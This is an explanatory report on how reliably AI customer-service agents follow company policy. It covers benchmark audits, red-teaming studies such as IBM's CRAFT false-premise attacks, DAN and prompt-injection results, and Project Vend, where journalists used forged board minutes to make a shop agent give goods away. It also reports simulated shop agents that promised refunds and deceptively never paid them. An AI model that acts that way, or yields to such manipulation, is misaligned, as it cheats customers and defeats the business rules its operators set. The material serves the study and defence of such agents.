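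They add that the reliability a company needs depends on who sees the output first. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten might be useful to staff who check its suggestions, as in the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, but unacceptable if it pays refunds on its own.

### Faulty tasks and simulated customers

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, because an audit by Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24. Some had wrong answers in the grading key, and others were ambiguous. If the grading key includes a refund that policy forbids, an agent has to break the policy to pass. Accuracy was much higher on the clean tasks than on the full set, but consistency did not reliably improve. The faulty tasks had made models look less able than they were, but they don't explain why the same model passes a task on one run and fails it on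 the next. With only 26 tasks, each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of the score.

Sierra has since corrected many tasks, drawing on an audit by Amazon and on suggestions from Anthropic and others.

The models playing the customers make mistakes too. When Barres and colleagues had people review conversations from their 2025 tests, the reviewers found customer errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Most did no harm, but in 13% of airline conversations the error made the task impossible. A perfect agent would then have scored about 87% on a single attempt at the airline tasks. If those errors occurred at random, its pass^4 would have been about 57%, so customer errors alone can make an agent look unreliable. The problem seems smaller in the voice test, where Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failed calls and traced between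 79% and 90% of the failures to the agent.

Research groups also use different models to play the customer. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and *MAD-OPD* used Claude Opus 4.6. Published scores on the same tasks may therefore not be comparable.

Sierra has a commercial interest in the results, because low scores suggest that companies need help turning a general model into a working support agent, which is what Sierra sells. But it publishes the tasks and code, and outsiders such as the Princeton researchers have run them independently. Publication also carries a risk, because developers can train models on similar tasks. Li and colleagues raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on their own test from 51.7% to 60.8% by training it in the same simulated environment. Such training may or may not help a model follow another company's rules.

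A shop can avoid some of these problems by testing an agent on its own policy. It could take 100 past cases, have experienced staff agree on the right outcome of each, and run every case ten times. In 2025, Barres and colleagues paid about 15 cents per simulated conversation for both models, so 1,000 conversations would have cost around $150, plus the staff's time.

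## Experiments with customers who seek refunds they are not owed

The simulated customers in τ-bench don't plan how to get round a company's rules. A real customer who has missed a refund deadline may invent an excuse, and may open a new chat if the first one ends in a refusal. Two studies from 2025 measured how often these tactics work, one with agents that could change bookings and orders, the other with models that could only write a reply. The models in both studies are now old, and tests from 2026 suggest that newer ones are very good at ignoring crude attempts to override their instructions but still give in too often to a plausible story.

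### How IBM built its test

In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) describe two tools they developed at IBM Research. τ-break is a set of 50 customer requests that an agent must not carry out. CRAFT is a program that plays a customer who knows the policy and looks for a way round it.

Twenty of the requests come from τ-bench's airline tasks. To find them, the researchers ran all 50 airline tasks with an agent that had no policy and did whatever the customer wanted. They compared its actions with τ-bench's answer key and checked by hand any that weren't in the key. If one of these actions broke a rule, for example by cancelling a non-refundable ticket or selling insurance after the booking, they added the task to τ-break.

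This method didn't suit the retail tasks, because the policy allowed most of what those customers wanted. The researchers therefore added a rule that the agent must ask for a secret token and check it with a new tool before changing an order. They applied the rule to 30 ordinary retail tasks and set the tool to reject every token, so any agent that changed an order broke the rule.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the user gets the agent to take the forbidden action. An attack fails if the agent gets confused and does nothing, even though the agent has also failed as an assistant. A promise to take the action doesn't count either, so the chatbot's agreement to sell a Tahoe for one dollar would not have been a success.

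CRAFT uses language models in four roles. One finds the rules that block the customer's request. Another picks a false premise under which the rules would allow it, for example that the customer bought insurance. A third lists true facts the customer should withhold, and the fourth talks to the agent and adapts to its answers. For comparison, the researchers also had a model make the same forbidden requests without any planned tactics. They ran every request four times.

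### How far a plain request got

With GPT-4o playing both the customer and the agent, CRAFT succeeded in 56 of 80 airline attempts (70%), compared with 34 of 80 (42.5%) for the plain user.

The plain user's result is more worrying for a company than the planned attack's, because simply asking produced about 60% as many forbidden changes. An honest customer who doesn't know that the cheapest tickets can't be changed might ask in much the same way and get the change. Software that looks for lies or suspicious wording would find nothing in that conversation. The company needs an agent that looks up the ticket and applies the rule, and GPT-4o was poor at this even with the cooperative customers in τ-bench.

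Well-known tricks added little to a plain request. Emotional pressure succeeded in 50% of attempts, and stubborn repetition and direct prompt injection each succeeded in 47.5%. DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a long role-play text that people once used to get ChatGPT to ignore its rules, succeeded in 35%, which was worse than a plain request. With only 20 requests, the differences between these methods could easily be due to chance, but CRAFT's lead over all of them is much larger.

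Most of that lead came from the false premise. When the researchers removed the role that chose the premise, CRAFT's success rate fell to 46.6%, close to the plain user's rate. Removing the role that analysed the policy reduced the rate to 55%, while removing the advice on what to conceal lowered it by only 2.5 percentage points. A lie that fits the company's rules therefore seems to work much better than pressure or a general order to disobey.

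CRAFT had the agent's full policy, which most customers would not have. But a determined customer might get much of it, because airlines publish their fare rules and outsiders can sometimes recover a chatbot's hidden instructions, as Kaya and colleagues did.

The other agents were not clearly better. With GPT-4o still playing the customer, CRAFT's success rate ranged from 53.8% against DeepSeek-V3 to 80% against Qwen2.5. Against DeepSeek-V3, CRAFT's planning raised the success rate by barely a percentage point over the plain user's.

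### Why the retail agent held out

In retail, the plain user never got GPT-4o to break the rule, and CRAFT succeeded in 3 of 120 attempts (2.5%). These results don't show that shops are safer than airlines, because the retail requests tested only a rule about identity checks, and the customers mostly wanted things the shop would normally allow. The requests didn't test whether the agent would refund headphones on day 45.

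The rule probably explains much of the gap. It has no exceptions, and the tool returns a clear rejection just before the agent decides, so the agent has to weigh the customer's story against that rejection. An airline agent, by contrast, has to look up the fare, the insurance and the booking date, then work out which conditions apply. Some exceptions also depend on the customer's reason for cancelling, such as illness, which the agent may be unable to confirm. Nakash and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they could have done so by giving the airline agent a tool that returned yes or no on whether a ticket qualified for cancellation.

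Not every agent stopped after a clear rejection. CRAFT got Qwen2.5 to change the order in 31.7% of attempts, either without a check or despite a failed one. The agent could still call the tool that changed orders, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt. Ordinary code could have blocked the tool until the check succeeded.

### One success is enough

A dishonest customer needs the agent to go wrong only once, so the right measure for attacks is pass@k (at least one success in k attempts), not pass^k. If researchers attack a request n times and c of those attacks succeed, then:

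pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k runs in which every attack failed. Suppose one of four attacks on a request succeeded. Then pass@1 is 25%. Three of the six possible pairs of runs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 50%. The full set of four includes the success, so pass@4 is 100%.

CRAFT's success rate against GPT-4o in the airline test rose from 70% with one attempt per request to 79.2% with two and 85% with four. The plain user's rate rose from 42.5% with one attempt to 60% with four. If every request had carried the same 70% chance of success on each attempt, CRAFT would have succeeded at least once on about 99% of requests in four attempts. It succeeded on 17 of the 20 because the agent refused the other three every time.

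CRAFT learned nothing from one attempt to the next, so a real customer, who can drop an excuse that failed, might do better. The customer service agent also began each run with no record of the others. But a real customer's attempts usually concern the same order, so a company can note each refusal on that order and send the third request to staff.

How easily a model can be manipulated can depend on where it works and how many attempts an attacker makes. In an Anthropic test of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, a prompt injection against an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the model withstood all 200 attempts.

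### Reminders in the prompt

Nakash and colleagues tried three ways of strengthening the agent's prompt. One put the policy between tags and told the agent to follow the policy over everything else, including the user. Another repeated the whole policy before each reply, in case the agent lost track of it in a long conversation. The last repeated only the rules relevant to the request. The results below are for CRAFT's attacks on GPT-4o in the airline test.

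| Change to the prompt | Success on one attempt | Success within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 85% |
| Policy ranked above the user | 57.5% | 80% |
| Whole policy repeated | 52.5% | 75% |
| Relevant rules repeated | 36.2% | 55% |

Repeating the relevant rules helped most. It roughly halved CRAFT's success rate on a single attempt but reduced it by only about a third over four attempts, because an attacker who is refused once may succeed by trying again. With the reminder, the agent refused 9 of the 20 requests on all four attempts, up from 3.

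The benefit was smaller across all five models. On average, reminding the models of the relevant rules reduced CRAFT's success rate on one attempt from about 68% to 51%, but CRAFT still succeeded on 76% of requests within four attempts. (The paper's text gives a figure above 80%, which doesn't match its appendix.) For Llama 3.3, CRAFT succeeded on 90% of requests within four attempts with or without the reminder.

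Even with the reminder, the plain user still got the forbidden action from GPT-4o in 25% of attempts. τ-break contains only forbidden requests, so the results also can't show whether the reminders made agents refuse honest customers. Lei and colleagues' test of a similar reminder on the cheaper model showed that this is a real risk.

### Ten kinds of business

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) covered more kinds of business in less depth. Zhang, a researcher at the University of Washington, wrote instructions for assistants in ten settings, including an airline, a hotel, a bank and a car dealer, and used 100 scripts in which a customer tries to gain something improperly. Five models each wrote one reply to every script. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 then graded the replies from 0 to 5 for how far they went along with the customer, and Zhang counted a 4 or 5 as a successful attack.

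Airline support was the easiest target, with a success rate of about 56%, followed by the hotel front desk at 28%. The rates for the bank, the car dealer and the shopping hotline were between 13% and 17%, and those for the housing, healthcare and second-hand marketplace assistants were 6% or below.

Airlines may be unusually exposed to manipulation, because fare rules contain many exceptions that a customer can falsely claim. The airline result and IBM's are both consistent with this, but the scripts differed from one business to another, with only about ten for each. A few clever airline scripts or vague airline instructions could produce the same gap, so it is weak evidence that a hotel's agent would be half as easy to manipulate as an airline's.

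After adjusting for the setting and the judge, Zhang estimated a success probability of 0.265 for DeepSeek v3.2, 0.225 for GPT-5, 0.140 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.085 for GPT-4o and 0.065 for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 was much more capable than GPT-4o, yet it went along with the customer more than twice as often. This may be partly because the most effective method splits an improper instruction into harmless-looking parts for the model to put together, and a more capable model may be better at that. Zhang did not test this explanation.

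The rates for GPT-4o look much lower than in IBM's airline test, but the two studies measured different things. Zhang's models had no tools, so they could agree to a refund but not issue one. They also wrote only the first reply, so the study doesn't cover cases where a customer wears an agent down over ten messages, or where an agent is agreeable at first but refuses after looking up the order.

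The grading is another weakness, because no person checked the scores and both judges graded their own replies as well as others. The judges ranked the five types of attack in the same order and gave success rates less than two points apart, so the ranking is unlikely to result from errors peculiar to one judge. But both could still wrongly score the same polite, evasive reply as agreement. Zhang recommends having people check a sample.

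### Orders to ignore the rules

Current models rarely obey a user who tells them to ignore the company's instructions, at least in their developers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of such direct attacks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted about 99.95%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

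Training accounts for at least part of the progress. IBM's researchers found that telling agents in the prompt that the policy outranked the user made little difference on average, and they suggested that training might work better. OpenAI has since trained a version of GPT-5 Mini to handle conflicting instructions, and its score on conflicts between the developer and the user rose from 0.83 to 0.95. A support agent faces this kind of conflict when a customer disputes the shop's rules.

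The near-perfect scores warrant some caution because OpenAI produced the attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also uses in training, so the models have in effect practised against it. *ANGLER* (2026) tests web-browsing agents against an attacker that adapts to them. Direct prompt injection succeeded 32.5% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 32.9% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Web agents do different work from support agents, but these results suggest the problem is not solved.

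Instructions hidden in documents have also become less effective. In OpenAI's tests, resistance to these indirect attacks rose from 96.23% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% with Astra. Gray Swan, an outside security company, allowed up to 15 attempts at each scenario and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one would succeed against Astra, down from 27.0% against Sol. This is a substantial improvement for a shop that accepts repair reports and receipts from customers, but someone who submitted 15 forged reports could still succeed.

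### A plausible story

The closest recent equivalent of IBM's experiment tests persuasion instead of orders. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a retail agent 33 tools and a policy that the customer can't see. A model plays the customer, who has a believable story and tries another approach whenever the agent refuses. The test covers 17 situations, such as a late return or a refund sent to an unapproved destination, each in nine versions with different names, orders and other details.

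If every approach fails, the customer gives up and asks for an alternative that the policy allows, if there is one. For example, a customer who can't have a refund sent to a new email address might accept it on the gift card already on their account. An agent fails the test if it takes a forbidden action, or if it resists the manipulation but doesn't complete the permitted request.

| Model | Took a forbidden or unauthorised action | Left the permitted request undone | All failures |
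|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% | 22.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.4% | 20.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.4% | 23.5% | 35.9% |

In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol yielded to about one in 2,000 direct orders to ignore its rules, but it took a forbidden action in about one in eight of these conversations. Such orders are easy to recognise as attacks, whereas a customer who says that a supervisor has already approved the refund sounds like many honest customers, and the agent has to notice that the records contain no such approval.

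Opus 4.8 handled one such customer well in the published conversations. Over fifteen messages, the customer tried eight approaches to get a refund sent to a new address. The agent checked the account, found no approval and refused each time. It then suggested the gift card on file, which would also hide the return from a friend, as the customer had asked, and completed the refund.

In another conversation, a customer wanted a new sofa without having the damaged one inspected, and behaved as if the inspection had already happened. The agent shipped the replacement and recorded that a technician had written off the old sofa, although no technician had visited. An audit might miss the error because the order record appears to contain a legitimate reason for the loss.

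All three models in the table took forbidden actions much less often than GPT-4o did in IBM's airline test. Some of that is probably real progress, but TACT-Bench has different rules and its customer can't read them, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The results are also imprecise because the test has only 17 basic situations. The researchers estimate that one model's overall failure rate could be off by about 18 percentage points either way.

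The larger problem for these models was completing permitted tasks after a long argument about something forbidden. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol often failed to do so, although they completed all 23 of the basic permitted tasks in separate conversations with honest customers. The attack success rate doesn't count these failures. An honest customer who asks for an exception, argues a little and then accepts the standard refund might also fail to receive it.

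Failure also depended heavily on the rule. Averaged over six models, including three weaker ones, agents failed in 91% of the conversations about where to send a refund and 48% of those about late returns, but in none about final-sale goods. These figures combine both kinds of failure, so 91% is not the share of misdirected refunds that went through. The differences suggest that a company should test each rule separately, since an average would hide a rule on which agents nearly always fail.

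### Friendly customers and warnings

Hashemi Rad and colleagues also had the customer begin with an unrelated, honest request, such as naming an authorised person to collect an order, and start the manipulation once the agent had dealt with it. Overall failures rose to 42% for Opus 4.8 and 51% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers think the successful first request builds trust. The agent may also just tend to keep agreeing once it has started. The length of the conversation doesn't seem to explain the rise, because spreading the original attack over more messages did not increase failures.

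Sending the whole policy again before the manipulation began did not help. In the conversations that the researchers could compare, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini together failed 50.4% of the time without the reminder and 51.3% with it. This suggests that forgetting the policy was not the main problem. IBM's reminders might still help newer models, since they came before every reply and worked best when they contained only the relevant rules.

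A warning about fraud can work much better. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, tested personal assistants, which act for their owner, against simulated fraudsters who posed as people the owner trusted. The fraudster got money or sensitive information from GPT-5.4 in 18.1% of 160 Chinese-language scenarios. Safety instructions in the prompt cut the rate to 0.6%, or one scenario. When the fraudster added prompt injections to the story, the same instructions cut the rate only from 68.8% to 45.0%. All the scenarios were attacks, so the test didn't measure how often the more cautious assistant would refuse honest requests.

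The newer GPT-6 fell for 16.9% of the plain stories and 42.5% of those with injections. It did little better than GPT-5.4 on the plain stories but much better on those with injections, which fits with OpenAI's progress against overrides. Claude Opus 4.6 fell for 35.0% of the plain stories but only 15.6% of those with injections, perhaps because the crude instructions gave the fraudster away. The results for plain stories are more useful to a shop, because its dishonest customers are more likely to lie about a delivery date than to write fake system messages.

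Written instructions also help when nobody is lying. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases. A policy on when to ask the user for approval reduced this rate to 7.4%, and reduced Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. A better prompt can therefore prevent many honest errors, even if it would not stop a persistent liar.

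Buyers can't judge how well an agent resists manipulation from how well it handles ordinary requests. In the customer service part of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a collection of attack tests, agents that completed nearly the same share of honest tasks differed widely in how often direct attacks succeeded. A low attack success rate can also be misleading. Many attacks on one model failed only because it wasn't capable of carrying out the forbidden task. An agent that can't use the refund tool won't pay dishonest customers or those who are owed a refund.

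## Project Vend, a shop run by Claude

The customers in those experiments were programs or scripts, and no money changed hands. In early 2025 Anthropic put Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office, with real goods for sale, and let staff bargain with the model. Anthropic ran the trial, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents run businesses. The shop lost money at first. A later version rarely lost money in any week, but people who tried to trick it could still get things they weren't entitled to.

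### What the model controlled

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. For about a month, an agent that Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic's *Project Vend* quotes part of the system prompt, which told the agent that it owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

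The agent could search the web, change prices at the checkout and email suppliers. Those emails went to Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent. Andon Labs staff also stocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so the agent kept notes on its balance and expected cash flow.

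Unlike most support agents, which apply a policy that somebody else wrote, Claude had a goal and considerable freedom in how to reach it. The published part of its prompt contains no rule about discounts or refunds. Andon's founders expected it to study sales and to stock an unusual item only if several people wanted it. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, they recall that it instead tried to get whatever anyone asked for. They had built the first version in about three days, mostly from the code for Vending-Bench, their simulation of a vending machine business.

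### Free cubes and a false payment account

Anthropic's staff immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was much worse at refusing discounts. People talked it into issuing discount codes, and others used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

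One employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent said this was an excellent point and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The agent also lost money without being persuaded to. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they would cost, and sold some for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send money to a payment account that did not exist, an error similar to the login policy that Cursor's bot invented. When someone offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when the agent bought a large batch of cubes to resell at a loss.

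The agent's strangest errors came at the end of March 2025. It described a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist. The next morning, it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what triggered these errors.

### $50,000 of credit for $1,000

By August 2025 Andon had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, running on six different models, and had sold more than $14,000 of goods to more than 500 people. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the machines had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon's staff regularly stepped in. The agents often gave discounts when explicitly instructed not to, so the missing rule in the first shop's prompt can't fully explain the discounts there.

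One of the report's examples helps to separate bad arithmetic from bad judgement. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, and offered one customer $50 of store credit at that price. A second customer, whom the report calls Ben, asked for 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first offered him $1,000 of credit, which would have cost the shop nothing. When Ben told it to do the sum properly, it multiplied 50 by 1,000, got $50,000 and called the deal an incredible investment. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. Andon puts the loss at $49,000, though the shop had promised future goods, not cash.

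The agent multiplied correctly but did not check whether the shop could afford the result. It could have worked this out earlier, but did so only when somebody asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. It then estimated that the goods would cost about $493,000 against $40 of revenue, asked Andon for advice, and cancelled orders. It had also agreed to sell someone a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, much as the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot had agreed to sell a Tahoe.

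A different weakness let people order MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed the agent only the name on a customer's Slack profile, so the agent could not tell an Andon employee from someone who had copied that employee's profile. A more capable model would have had the same problem. No laptops were bought, because a person had to approve every purchase.

### The second version of the shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes a shop run by newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent now had software for tracking customers and orders, and its stock list always showed what each item had cost. It could use a browser to check prices on suppliers' websites, and it could send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. Anthropic also rewrote the agent's instructions, but it did not train a model for the job or add new defences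 against manipulation.

The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting them. Prices rose and promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic. This requirement was still only an instruction in a prompt. It may have worked better than a ban on discounts because it told the agent to look something up, whereas a ban requires it to disappoint the customer.

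Andon and Anthropic also added a supervising agent, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive. It set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts then fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the supervisor approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. The number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled.

Refunds can cost a shop more than discounts. Suppose a cube costs the shop $60 and sells for $90. A 20% discount leaves a profit of $12, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the cube loses the shop $60. Some of the extra refunds may have been justified, since the shop was also handling more orders. Even so, Anthropic concludes that the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

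Andon's founders say the supervisor would agree to an exception when the shopkeeper explained that a customer was in a difficult situation. The supervisor ran on the same underlying model and received only the shopkeeper's account. One of its published messages sets a minimum profit margin of 50% but no limit on refunds, so the shopkeeper's concessions may have shifted to refunds.

A separate agent that designed and sold branded clothing did better. Anthropic credits this partly to a clear division of work, which let the shopkeeper concentrate on food and drink.

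The shop still made poor decisions when dealing with customers. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the supervisor was ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered them a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the supervisor's name, it accepted one person's unsupported claim that a whole department had voted his way. It later announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the real chief executive, and the people running the project had to reverse this.

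### Three weeks in a newsroom

In November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, wrote about it in an article that To Vima republished. The shop had a touch-screen and a camera she had fixed on top, but no locks or sensors, so it relied on customers to be honest.

The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7 and kept to its rules while only a few people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told it that it was breaking an invented company rule and had to stop charging. It set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, all of which it gave away, and ended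 up more than $1,000 in debt. (The paper returned the PlayStation.)

After a week, the journalists got the second version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and the supervising agent. It ended the giveaway and for a while refused price cuts and special orders. Long then presented forged company papers, including board minutes that suspended the supervisor's authority and all sales for profit. The two agents discussed the papers, accepted them and made everything free again.

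This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two versions, since the same newsroom tried both within three weeks. The second resisted simple requests but gave in to forged documents, which take more effort to produce. The journalists also had a week's practice by then, so the trial can't be used to measure how much stronger the new system was. In both versions, the most damaging lie was about who had the authority to set prices, and neither agent had a reliable way to check it. False premises also worked better than pressure in IBM's experiments.

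Anthropic and Andon suggested that the agent may have failed because its context window filled up and it lost track of its goals. This explanation fits Long's 140 messages better than it fits the forged minutes, because an agent with its entire prompt in view would still lack information about whether the board existed. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the project, also said the model had fewer safeguards than the ones Anthropic's customers use. So a company using the public model might see fewer such failures.

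### The people who bargained with the shop

Project Vend's customers were unusual, because Anthropic's staff knew how language models work and enjoyed testing this one, and the journalists were looking for a story. Andon reports that at most of its sites people made several attempts a day to fool the agents. The project was therefore useful for finding weaknesses but a poor way to estimate what an ordinary shop would lose. The sums were also small, at about $28 of sales per user across Andon's seven machines by August 2025. People who cheated the shop risked very little because the experiment invited it, whereas a customer who forges documents to get a free PlayStation from a real shop may face prosecution.

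Anthropic judged the first agent against what it would expect of a human manager, but no human ran the same shop for the same customers. A person in that job might also have given discounts to friends, but would have been very unlikely to sell a Cybertruck for $1.

### Which failures came from a wish to please

Anthropic said the first shop's failures occurred because the agent lacked suitable tools and detailed instructions, and because its training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. In December, Anthropic still suspected that this training caused many of the problems, and compared the models' decisions to those of "a friend who just wants to be nice".

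The agent's lack of tools explains fairly well why it sold items below cost. Once it could see what each item had cost and had to research new products before quoting, it set better prices. But Anthropic changed the model at about the same time and kept adjusting the system, with no clear boundary between the phases. It didn't test the new model and the new tools separately, so it's unknown how much each contributed.

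Memory failures are harder to distinguish from compliance. When the discount codes came back, the agent may have lost its earlier decision among hundreds of messages, or it may have remembered the decision and yielded to the next person who asked. Anthropic names learning and memory as substantial problems in the first phase. Arithmetic errors seem to have mattered less. The agent that sold Ben his credit got the sum right, and when the supervisor miscalculated the gap between $2,649.20 of revenue and a $15,000 target as $12,287.25, the figure was only $63.55 too low.

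The remaining explanation is a readiness to please, which several facts support. Andon found the same tendency in all its agents, including ones built on models from different companies. A second agent, built on the same model and told to protect profits, still approved most of the concessions it was asked for. Reminding an agent of its profit goal helped, which suggests that the agent already had the goal but gave it too little weight relative to the customer's wishes.

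Readiness to please accounts for many of the discounts and free goods, but not for all of the shop's losses. An agent that only wanted to please would have accepted the Irn-Bru offer, which would have pleased the customer and made about $85 before delivery costs. The false payment account didn't please anyone either.

The drop in discounts is also weaker evidence than it looks that the agent got better at refusing them. Anthropic says that better prompts helped, but also that its staff had grown tired of asking for deals and moved on to other tricks, so part of the drop may reflect fewer requests.

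### Later shops

Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune in June 2026 that the office shop had become "a bit boring" after six months, and that he doubted humans could do much better. He offered no human results for comparison, and Andon sells this kind of testing. His co-founder Axel Backlund told Latent Space, more modestly, that the latest models were less likely to quote prices that were too low.

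For a Fortune conference, Andon had an agent buy supplies while about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tried to break it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the agent refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that presented a request as official. These refusals don't necessarily show progress since the newsroom trial, because the first shop had also refused sensitive items, and refusing to buy a gun doesn't test whether an agent would give away crisps. The agent was worse at staying organised. With dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event.

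In April 2026 Andon opened Andon Market, a full-sized shop in San Francisco. Ryan, writing for the trade publication RetailWire, reports that Andon gave an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and the task of making a profit. Luna chose the goods, set the prices and hired staff. By September the money was down to $60,000, according to SFGate, as quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Revenue was far below the cost of running the model, and the reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon.

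These losses came from stocking things that few people wanted, much more than from generosity. Luna also stopped using its scheduling tool and kept the rota in its own notes, which became so muddled that the shop closed at weekends when staff were due to work. It then told a customer that the closure was meant to give the team a rest. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna forgot a policy it had written itself, then dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Staff also deserve some of the credit for the shop's successes. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

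Andon's café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona, had a better start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers its first two weeks, when curiosity about the AI may have brought in many of the customers.

### Models that keep the refund

Andon's simulations suggest that newer models can make the opposite mistake. In one run of Vending-Bench, a simulated customer asked for a refund on a faulty product. Claude Opus 4.6 promised to pay, but it wrote in its reasoning that every dollar mattered, and it never sent the money. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post from May 2026, reports that Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, also used similar deceptive practices. Opus 4.8 did not lie about refunds, but it performed worse as a business. Its successor, Opus 5, paid customers only $8.54 across six runs of a version in which agents compete, according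 to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

Simulated customers are easier to ignore than colleagues on Slack, so these results don't show that Opus 5 would have resisted the Journal's reporters. But they do show that language models differ in how willing they are to make concessions. The first shop's agent was also told to make a profit, but it gave its goods away. Petersson and Backlund attribute the change to newer training methods that reward models for completing tasks. They found that the prompt matters too, because the dishonesty stopped when they told models that only ethical conduct counted towards their score. A shop that switches to a newer model should therefore check refused refunds as carefully as approved ones.

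## PolicyGuard and checks placed outside the model

The supervising agent in Anthropic's shop was a weak check, partly because it had only the shopkeeper's account of each case. PolicyGuard also uses a second model to approve or reject what the first one proposes, but this model reads the whole conversation and the company's written policy. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found that the second model made airline support agents more consistent, mainly by stopping changes that the policy forbade. It is still a language model and still makes mistakes. Ordinary code can completely rule out some mistakes, but only where the company's records contain the answer.

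### How PolicyGuard checks an action

PolicyGuard examines only tool calls that would change a record, such as a cancellation, and lets lookups through. Software holds each of these calls before it reaches the database and sends the second model the proposed action, the policy and the conversation so far, including the results of earlier lookups. The second model marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. Its instructions are to trust facts from lookups and not the customer's word. If it blocks the call, the agent gets a short message about what is missing, such as the customer's agreement to the price.

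The second model needs to see the conversation because many policy rules depend on what people have said. Kang and colleagues counted 43 requirements in τ-bench's airline policy, 29 of which depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup. For example, the agent's request to book a flight looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to it. When the researchers hid the conversation from the second model, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that called for a change.

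They tested two versions. The raw-policy version gives the second model the policy as the company wrote it. The checklist version adds a list of requirements for each tool, which GPT-5.4 wrote from the policy. For a booking, the list includes offering travel insurance and getting the customer's clear yes to the full details. The list is a guide, and the original policy takes precedence.

### What the second model improved

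Kang and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks four times with each of three agents, using the same model for the agent and the check. They also tested ToolGuard, an existing set of checks in ordinary code that can't read the conversation. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed in all four runs (pass^4).

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard, raw policy | PolicyGuard, checklist |
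|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

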